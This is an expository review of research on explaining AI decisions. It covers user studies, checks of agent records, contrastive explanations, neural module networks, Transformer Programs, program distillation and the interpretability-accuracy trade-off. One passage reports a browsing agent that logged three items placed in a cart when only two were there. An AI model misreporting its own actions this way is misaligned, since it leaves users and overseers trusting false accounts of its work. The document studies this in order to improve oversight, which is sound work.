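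Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online for six experiments. Participants predicted the computer's recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict. The researchers analysed the results of 367 people. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the tasks fairly well.

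The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly:

| Change to the explanation | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each rule's result | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining new concepts separately instead of writing them out in the rules | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of the same terms | 1.9 | 0.9 |

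A "new concept" here is a combination of conditions, such as "calm or nodding", that the rules use repeatedly. Both effects of new concepts were statistically significant in both settings. The effects of longer explanations were significant in only one setting, and the effects of repetition were not significant in either. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, so people coped with complexity mainly by taking longer.

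A new concept slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines. A high-level primitive with an unfamiliar name is a new concept. Suppose a restaurant assistant finds the median price by sorting the dishes, counting them and taking the middle one. A primitive called Median saves two lines, but a guest who doesn't know the word may need longer to learn it than to read the three steps. GetLargest also saves a line, and nearly everyone knows what "largest" means.

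The exchange rate is only approximate. Readers can skim a set of rules for the one that applies, but they have to follow the steps of a program in order. Participants also had little time to get used to a concept, while a developer who sees Median every day has to learn it only once. A library for developers can therefore contain specialised primitives that would not suit explanations for customers.

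More surprisingly, separate definitions slowed people down. This is partly because each definition added a line, but the explanations had three new concepts on average, and three extra lines should take only about three seconds to read. Lage and colleagues suggest the definitions may also have made the explanations harder to scan. An earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also found that people read concepts faster, and liked them better, when the rules spelled them out. An assistant could likewise say "I took the price in the middle" instead of using the word "median" and defining it elsewhere.

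According to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people were most accurate when explanations had at most eight concepts, though the largest group of participants wanted fewer than 16. Concepts aren't steps, so the result doesn't mean that a program should have at most eight steps.

### Lay people and a model's mistakes

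People who can predict what a model will do may still not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested both abilities in 3,800 lay people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. For some, the model used two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, and for others it used eight. For each model, some participants saw the weight of every feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments.

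As the researchers expected, people were best at predicting the output of the two-feature model when they could see its weights. But they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than those of the eight-feature black box.

To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models overpriced it because they added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

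One possible reason is that these participants had first guessed what the model would predict. People who could see the weights guessed more accurately, so they may already have had too high a price in mind. In the third experiment, participants instead wrote their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared.

The fourth experiment left out the guessing, and the difference came back. This suggests that the weights also distracted people from the odd layout. When the researchers added a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the price more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

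These experiments show that an explanation can pass the prediction test without helping people find errors, though they tested only one kind of model, and a list of weights is quite different from a list of steps. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's details until the user asks for them, as DAISY already does with its explanations. They also suggest warning users about unusual cases. For example, if the entry for Paris had no population, DAISY could warn the user before naming the largest city in France.

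### When the process looks reasonable

Agents that use a web browser often show users a record of their actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can check such records in three studies with 12 participants each. Participants in the first two studies were employees of a large technology company who had experience with agents, so lay users might do worse.

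In the first study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had put three items in an online shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. DAISY's explanations avoid false reports like this because they come from the operations that ran, but a user could still overlook a line correctly reporting that the program used an estimate.

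The second study compared three summaries of an agent's work. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order, like a program trace. The *citation* summary explained the answer in text and linked it to screenshots. The *specification* summary listed the conditions that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. In a task about an annual pass, for example, the agent might assume that the family won't bring guests.

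| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

With the flowchart, participants missed most of the wrong answers. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". The comparison is weak because each summary came with different tasks. The specification also took longest to check. Participants sometimes found the specification confusing without the steps, and they consulted the agent's full record more often than with the other summaries.

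Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed an interface that combined requirements and assumptions with the agent's steps. In the third study, participants found errors faster with it than with the old one, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error with the new interface, they were more confident that the agent was right.

This is a problem for one of Wahde's examples, in which a vehicle explains to a passenger why it has accelerated. He describes this as reassuring and writes that it shouldn't be the passenger's job to find faults. That is fair if the vehicle works, but a sensible-sounding reason could be just as reassuring when the vehicle has misread the road ahead.

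### Finding the wrong step

People check reasoning better when they know they are looking for a faulty step and can move through the steps easily. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants had to find the exact error in a language model's reasoning. They succeeded 66.1% of the time with ordinary text, about 80% with each of two interactive formats, and 85.2% with an interactive graph of the steps. The interactive formats included playback controls and a summary of the problem, so readers could go straight to the relevant steps.

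The graph and the flowchart were tested on different tasks, which may explain why the graph succeeded and the flowchart did poorly. In the graph experiment, the mistake was in one of the steps on the screen. A browsing agent's mistake may instead be that it never opened the right page, which a flowchart of its actions won't show. An interactive display might well have helped readers find the ascending sort, since that mistake is in one of the steps. But studying the steps won't reveal which cities are missing from a database.

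Breaking reasoning into steps also doesn't show people where to look. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that structured displays helped people notice where the reasoning changed direction. But participants agreed little on which steps were key, scoring only 0.11 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some participants began with the overall plan, some with the main assumptions, and others with repetitive passages that might show the model was struggling. Many found the reasoning too long and had trouble following its self-corrections and branches.

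Programs made of primitives avoid some of these difficulties. DAISY doesn't revise its reasoning partway through, and its explanations for simple questions are only a few lines long. But readers would still have to decide which lines to examine more closely.

### What developers do with a trace

Developers have more time and knowledge than lay users, and checking the system is part of their job. They can also use a model's structure to predict where it will fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from their model's weights that it valued extra bathrooms too highly, so they invented the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms to exploit that weakness. They note that the weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Showing the same weights to lay participants made them less likely to correct the model's error.

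In daily work, developers often don't read everything their AI tools produce. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who oversee AI agents mostly by spot checks and rules of thumb. It also cites a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details in their AI assistant's output. Four people are too few to show how common this is.

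These developers were supervising AI agents, whose records mix actions with a language model's commentary. Programs made of named primitives should be easier to check, because they have fewer steps and each step has a fixed meaning, but this is untested. None of the studies described here timed developers as they debugged such a program.

Developers could also use software to help them check explanations. One participant in *When the Chain Breaks* wanted a tool that reviews each step and flags possible errors. Such a tool would be relatively easy to build for a small library of primitives. For example, it could flag any program that answers a question about the "largest" item by sorting in ascending order and counting from the top. A developer would still have to think of that rule, but it would cover cities, rivers and every other category.

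### "Why this and not that?"

A trace shows what the system did, but a user who asks "Why Marseille?" may have expected Lyon and want to know why the system preferred Marseille. This calls for a *contrastive explanation*, which explains why one thing happened instead of another. It can leave out whatever the two cities have in common, such as that the system searched for cities or that both are in France. It only has to include that Marseille has 880,000 people and Lyon has 520,000.

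Some of the participants who checked browsing agents also wanted to know why an agent hadn't taken some other action. One recalled thinking, "why didn't you do that?" Several praised the list of assumptions, partly because it showed them the other options.

A system like DAISY could produce contrastive explanations from the lists that its steps leave in working memory:

1. The user names the answer she expected.
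2. The system looks for that answer in the list that each step produced.
3. It finds the first step at which the answer dropped out.
4. It reports the reason, with the relevant values for both answers.

With a correct program for the second largest city in France and the six-item database, the results would be:

| Question | Where the alternative drops out | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why not the Loire? | finding the cities | The Loire is a river. |
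| Why not Rome? | keeping those in France | Rome is in Italy. |
| Why not Lyon? | taking the second city | Lyon has fewer people than Marseille. |
| Why not Bordeaux? | before the first step | I have no entry for Bordeaux. |

The last answer reveals a gap in the database that the ordinary explanation would hide. A contrast would also expose the ascending sort. With Nice in the database, the faulty program answers "Lyon". A user who asks "Why not Marseille?" would learn that Lyon has the second smallest population and Marseille the third smallest. She would almost certainly notice that the system had counted from the wrong end.

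This kind of explanation is much easier to compute than the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, because it concerns a run that has already happened. But it works only if the user has an alternative in mind, and someone who knows nothing about French cities has no reason to ask about Marseille.

A trace also doesn't always show why the system chose one interpretation over another. For example, users can't learn from it why "largest" refers to population and not area unless somebody has recorded the reason.

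### Explanations as conversations

One explanation can't answer all of these questions without becoming too long. In a conversation, people start with a short answer and add to it when someone asks. Berman (2026), in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, studied how they do this in medical conversations and in an experiment where lay people discussed AI-assisted personality assessments. He found that people often explain a judgement by giving a claim and only some of the premises that support it. For example, "Paris, because it has 2.1 million people" leaves out that no other French city has as many, and a listener who doubts this can ask.

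Berman opens with a case in which people couldn't ask the system questions. In 2020, the Swedish public employment service introduced an AI tool that predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months and recommends what support to offer. The tool lists ten factors that influenced each recommendation, such as how long the person has been unemployed, but not how they influenced it. One caseworker said that staff sometimes couldn't understand "what tilts the scale if you get a no". The caseworker wanted to know why the answer was "no" rather than "yes", which a list of factors couldn't explain.

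Berman proposes a method that turns certain simple models, including linear ones, into short arguments. He designed it so that the conclusions people draw from an incomplete explanation still match how the model reasons. In a workshop about decisions on spinal surgery, orthopaedic surgeons found the explanations informative and could interpret them correctly. This does not mean they would also notice a wrong prediction, as the apartment experiments showed.

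Berman also describes formal rules for managing such conversations, including what to do when a question rests on a false assumption or has no available answer. For example, if a guest asks a restaurant assistant why it removed the lentil curry from her options when it had actually recommended the dish, the assistant should first correct her assumption, because inventing a reason would mislead her. He leaves the evaluation of his dialogue model to future work.

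Users can also explore a system's components through conversation. *MATCH* (Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken, 2025) describes a framework in which developers present an AI system as a chain of building blocks. Users can examine the blocks on a screen or ask a language model about them in a chat. Separate explanatory blocks deal with common questions, such as what would happen if an input were different. The language model can run the same blocks as the user, so it can base its answers on their output. In the paper's example, the system decides on loan applications, and an applicant could ask what would happen if her income were higher.

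The blocks can be neural networks, so seeing how they are connected doesn't reveal how each one works. The language model may also misreport a correct result. In the user study for *ReUseIt* (2025), a system for automating tasks on websites, participants wanted agents to give reasons for their decisions and let them open further details. But their trust could collapse if an agent misreported its own behaviour. A developer can reduce this risk by using the language model to interpret the user's question and fixed templates to produce the answer. If the model misinterprets "Why not Lyon?", the user may get an explanation about the wrong city, but the facts in it will still come from the trace.

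## How much capability does a restricted set give up?

Rudin argues that, for many decisions, a system can use readable steps without giving worse answers. Because any dataset is finite, many different models may fit it almost equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to read.

Suppose a court tests several models for predicting rearrest on 1,000 past cases, and the best one gets 70% right. Chance alone could shift that figure by almost three percentage points either way, so a model that gets 69% right may be just as good. If the 69% model consists of four short rules and the 70% model has thousands of parameters, the court can choose the rules with no measurable loss of accuracy.

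Rudin would allow a black box to make decisions that deeply affect people's lives only if its owner can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote. Few black boxes, if any, would meet this standard.

By this argument, a good simple model probably exists, but someone still has to find it. The argument works best for data whose columns already mean something to people, such as age, blood pressure or number of previous arrests, because a rule can use them directly. A pixel means nothing on its own, so rules about pixels would be unreadable even if they were accurate. Rudin's examples include computer vision, but an interpretable vision model first has to learn parts that people recognise.

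Language is similarly difficult because no list of patterns covers everything people might say. DAISY was usually right when it answered, but it left out about two thirds of the expected details in dialogues nobody had prepared for it. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) describes the structure of language as unknown and highly complex, which makes very flexible models ideal for it.

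### Questions about images

For a while, readable primitives held the record on one visual benchmark. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, built a neural module network with seven types of module:

| Module | Example of its job |
|---|---|
| Attention | find the red things |
| Relate | look to the right of this object |
| Same | find the things with the same colour as this one |
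| Query | read off the shape, or count the objects |
| Compare | check whether two sizes match |
| And | keep what is in both selections |
| Or | combine two selections |

To answer "What shape is the red thing behind the metal cube?", the network finds the metal things, keeps the cubes, finds what is behind them, keeps the red things and reads off the shape. Until the last step, the modules pass each other only a *mask*, a map that highlights part of the picture. People can check each mask to see whether the network picked out the right objects.

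The network answered 99.1% of the questions in CLEVR correctly. The best competing system scored 98.9%, people scored 92.6%, and two earlier module networks with inspectable steps scored 72.1% and 88.8%. The researchers also used the masks to improve the network, after noticing that it highlighted bits of empty background and blurred neighbouring objects together. Fixing both problems raised accuracy from 98.7% to 99.1%, and the precision of the masks from 0.41 to 0.98.

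The network did worse on a second test, in which Mascharka and colleagues trained it on pictures where cubes and cylinders never shared a colour, then swapped the colours. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 75.4%. The module for finding cubes missed a cyan cube because the training pictures contained none. An earlier network with less readable modules fell to 73.7%, so the readable masks probably did not cause the drop. After some extra training on the new colours, Mascharka's network scored 96.3% on them and still scored 96.9% on the old ones.

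These results are old, and CLEVR's artificial scenes are much simpler than photographs. In later systems, such as VisProg and ViperGPT, a language model writes a Python program that calls ready-made vision models. *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) notes that the fixed libraries of early systems often made them hard to adapt to new tasks. Newer systems, such as PyVision, let the model write its own tools for each question. This removes the limit of a fixed library, but nobody has checked the tools in advance.

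On current benchmarks, whether programs or other tools help depends on the question. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Set Program Synthesizer*, consider a shopper who points a phone at a supermarket shelf and asks which soda has the least sugar. The system has to find the sodas, read each one's sugar content and compare them. On a new benchmark of such questions, programs clearly beat models that go straight from picture to answer. But on BLINK, which tests basic perception, such as judging which of two points is closer, several earlier record scores came from methods without tools, according to *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026).

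A plausible explanation is that programs help more when the hard part is combining facts than when it is seeing them. Both papers date from spring 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

### Neural networks that convert to code

The systems above use neural networks as primitives. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) tried to make the network itself readable. They restricted a transformer so severely that, after training, a computer can convert it into an equivalent Python program.

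An ordinary transformer stores what it has worked out about each token in one long list of numbers, which all its components read and change. A *Transformer Program* instead has these restrictions:

- *Named variables.* Each component reads a few specific variables and writes its result to a new one, which no other component can change.
- *Matching rules.* An attention head, which moves information between positions, follows an explicit rule about which positions match. It either copies a value from the closest match or counts the matches.
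- *Lookup tables.* The other components are tables that turn a few values into one new value.

One small program reads a sequence such as "a 1 b 2 b 2 a" and has to give the number that followed the last letter when it appeared before:

1. At every position, the first head copies the token from the position before it. The 1 now has the label "a", and both 2s have the label "b".
2. At the final "a", the second head looks for a position labelled "a" and finds the 1.
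3. The program outputs 1.

Training works by making many small adjustments, so it can't start with such strict choices. A head may use a mixture of several variables at first, and training gradually narrows the mixture to one.

Friedman and colleagues reported that Transformer Programs had over 99% accuracy on five of seven small tasks, including sorting and reversing a sequence. The lowest accuracy was 75.7%, on ranking symbols by how often they occur. A Transformer Program also had an F1 of 76.1 at finding the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, compared with 70.5 for a small ordinary transformer. But ordinary transformers did better on most of the seven tasks, and by more than 50 points in the hardest setting, which had longer sequences and more symbols.

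The code was also long, at about 300 lines for a program that sorts up to eight symbols, not counting the weights used to choose the final answer. The program relied partly on rules of thumb. For example, one head looked for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. DAISY does the same job with one primitive, SortDescending, whose name people understand without reading any code.

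### Right symbols, wrong answers

These accuracy figures count individual symbols, which makes the programs look better than they are. If a program adds 27 and 35 and gets 61, half of its digits are right but the answer is useless. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained new programs and also counted complete answers. The table gives percentages for the best programs from their first round of training:

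| Task | Symbols right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Checking two types of bracket | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.9 | 16.5 |
| Adding one- and two-digit numbers | 75.1 | 2.7 |

Better training examples, a larger network and a different training time raised accuracy on addition to 76.3%. Changes proposed in a 2025 successor, *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, didn't help when Lee and colleagues tried them.

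The readable code did help the researchers find out why some programs failed. One program had to report how often each symbol occurs in a sequence. Given seven 4s, it counted them correctly but answered "six". None of its training examples had required the answer "seven", so it couldn't give that answer. The researchers added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, which were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

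The frequency-ranking programs were harder to understand. Given the sequence 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program should have answered "4, 3, 1" but answered "4, 4, 1". It had counted the 4s correctly, but a Transformer Program chooses each answer by adding up weighted scores, and the weights on that count caused the mistake. For second place, 3 would have beaten 4 by 15.89 to 15.80 without the count, but 4 won by 14.35 to 7.31 once it was included.

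The program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Although every line is readable, Lee and colleagues could explain only individual mistakes, not the whole method.

### Missing operations or poor training?

The restricted operations are only partly responsible for these failures. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, because a person can write a perfect program for many of the tasks with the same operations. Lee and colleagues found strong evidence for this. In one run, the network got 90.5% of additions completely right while it could still mix its options, but when they converted it to code at that point, the program got only 14.2% right.

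But the choice of operations still matters. To rank symbols, a program has to break ties by checking which symbol came first. The matching rules can test whether two things are equal, but not directly whether one position comes before another. The program that Lee and colleagues wrote by hand uses a lookup table for this, which grows roughly as *N*<sup>*V*</sup>, where *N* is the sequence length and *V* is the number of different symbols. With a length of 8 and 6 symbols, the table has about 260,000 entries. The researchers don't claim that this is the shortest solution, but a single "comes before" primitive would probably make most of the table unnecessary.

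These networks are all tiny, so comparing them with small ordinary transformers greatly understates how far they are behind current AI. General models can now solve major open problems in mathematics, as 25 Fields medallists acknowledged in a declaration. The best Transformer Program in Lee and colleagues' study still gets about a quarter of additions wrong.

### Adding a program to a general model

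Primitives can also extend what a model does instead of restricting it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes how to turn a strong model's work into a program that helps weaker ones. The strong model, or teacher, was Kimi-K3, and the process had five steps:

1. *Collect examples.* Kimi-K3 attempted 553 artificial tasks in shop customer service, telephone troubleshooting and tool search. The researchers kept the 539 records that reached the right result.
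2. *Write the primitives.* Claude 5 Opus wrote the 37 primitives from groups of similar steps. Each consists of instructions for a small language model, Granite-4.2-8B, with fixed types of input and output.
3. *Add checks and fallbacks.* Claude 5 Opus also wrote each primitive's fallback answer and its *verifier*, the code that checks its output. For example, a verifier rejects a quotation that doesn't appear in the source, or a formula that a computer can't evaluate.
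4. *Extract rules.* Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 125 rules in the records, such as checking that a bill shows as paid before proceeding.
5. *Search for a good program.* Starting from a short handwritten program, a search procedure added, removed and moved rules and primitives.

The search minimised

*f* = number of rules + 100 × *d*

where *d* measures how far a program's actions differ from the teacher's. A missing or wrong action counts as 1, and an action that is unnecessary or out of order counts as 0.5. The total is then divided by the number of actions the teacher took. If the teacher made five changes to a customer's account, and a program missed one and made one unnecessary change, *d* would be 1.5 / 5 = 0.3. The full measure also includes checks on the final result. An extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces *d* by more than 0.01, which keeps the program from growing without good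 reason.

For troubleshooting and tool search, the finished program writes a plan for another model, the student, to follow. In the shop, it checks each action the student proposes. For instance, it blocks any change to an order until the customer has agreed to the exact details.

The researchers tested four students, including Granite-4.2-8B itself. The table shows the percentage of new tasks each one completed, alone and with the program:

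| Student | Shop | Shop, with program | Telephone | Telephone, with program | Tool search | Tool search, with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-8B | 77.2 | 82.5 | 43.0 | 91.2 | 28.4 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 64.0 | 83.3 | 36.8 | 93.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 75.4 | 82.5 | 47.4 | 94.4 | 42.1 | 50.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 79.8 | 79.8 | 51.8 | 93.3 | 33.7 | 54.7 |

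The gain was largest in telephone troubleshooting, where the students mostly lacked the right procedure. Training the students directly on the teacher's records left them at 47% to 51% on these tasks. In the other two areas, direct training sometimes worked better than the program. For instance, it raised Nemotron 3 Super to 86.0% in the shop. Most figures come from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little.

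For the three Nemotron students, the program used 4.7 to 9.8 times as much computing per task as the student alone, partly because it called the small model 100 to 117 times. The extra computing doesn't explain the improvement. Without the program, the students completed at most 33% of the telephone tasks, even when Granite-4.2-8B used a similar amount of computing to plan and criticise their actions.

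The published results compare the program with other ways of helping the students, not with the teacher, Kimi-K3, on the same test, so they don't show how much of the teacher's ability the program keeps or whether it is cheaper to use. Kimi-K3 completed every telephone and tool-search task in the artificial set, but the researchers had removed tasks that nobody could solve.

Some of the improvement does not come from the teacher. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the short handwritten program alone raised the telephone score from 47.4% to 68.4%. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved that program without the teacher's records or the primitives, the score reached 75.4%, compared with 94.4% for the full method.

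The method also needs steps whose results code can check, so the researchers exclude tasks such as writing summaries. In tasks that suit the method, the student keeps all its general abilities, including its command of language. This helps explain why adding primitives can make a model more capable, while restricting a network to them makes it less capable. Forethought and the agent-native primitives described earlier also work alongside general models.

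### Is the trade-off real?

Two theoretical papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether interpretability always means giving something up. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, call the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy "an artefact of model design". Gambhir and colleagues consider a trade-off with expressiveness to be fundamental.

Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. The model has to use concepts such as "round" as the user does. Its output must depend only on those concepts, so if it recognises apples by size and roundness, changing the background must not change its answer. And it has to combine the concepts in ways the user can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

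They accept that such a model can lose information. If *Z* is the full input, *C* the concepts, *Ŷ* the model's prediction and *Y* the right answer, then

*I*(*Y*; *Ŷ*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *Z*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The concepts can't reveal more about the answer than the full input does, and the prediction can't reveal more than the concepts.

To recover what is missing, they add a *residual*, an unrestricted component that can use the whole input. They train the readable part separately, so the residual can't take over its work. Suppose a model has to decide whether a picture shows an apple or a ball:

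| | Apple | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the readable part | 2 | 3 |
| Score from the residual | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

The model answers "apple", although the readable part favours "ball". A user can still find out how much roundness matters, because changing that concept is meant to shift the total by the same amount with or without the residual. But the concepts alone don't explain the answer. Strictly, only the readable part, not the complete model, meets the condition that the output depends only on concepts.

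Barbiero and colleagues tested the idea on small language models trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With concepts alone, perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. This is direct evidence that a fixed vocabulary is too limited for language, even in simple stories. The residual closed most of the gap, but not all of it, so the abstract's claim that the models "match" ordinary ones is too strong. When they switched the residual off, perplexity returned to about the level of the concept-only model.

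They also examined Steerling-8B, a much larger language model with about 33,000 named concepts. Its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of these, which is far too many for a person to follow. Limiting the model to 16 concepts at a time made it easier to inspect but worse at predicting text.

Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability as being able to understand or approximate how a whole model works. They compare it to a short description length, so a highly complex model is uninterpretable by definition. Newton's law of gravity is easy to interpret because it has a simple form and one adjustable number, but that form can't describe language. Adding a large residual to a readable model would make the whole much harder to interpret by this standard, because the description would have to include the residual.

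The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. In both, a model loses range if people must be able to understand all of it. Barbiero and colleagues avoid the loss by leaving part of the model unexplained. Rudin's argument is compatible with both papers because it concerns accuracy on one task. Losing range does no harm if the task doesn't need it, as with a simple restaurant assistant.

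A restaurant could also copy the residual design by letting a language model handle any request that the assistant's library doesn't cover. The assistant could then respond to almost anything, but only answers from the library would come with a faithful list of steps. The developer could measure how many requests the library can handle alone by switching off the language model in tests.
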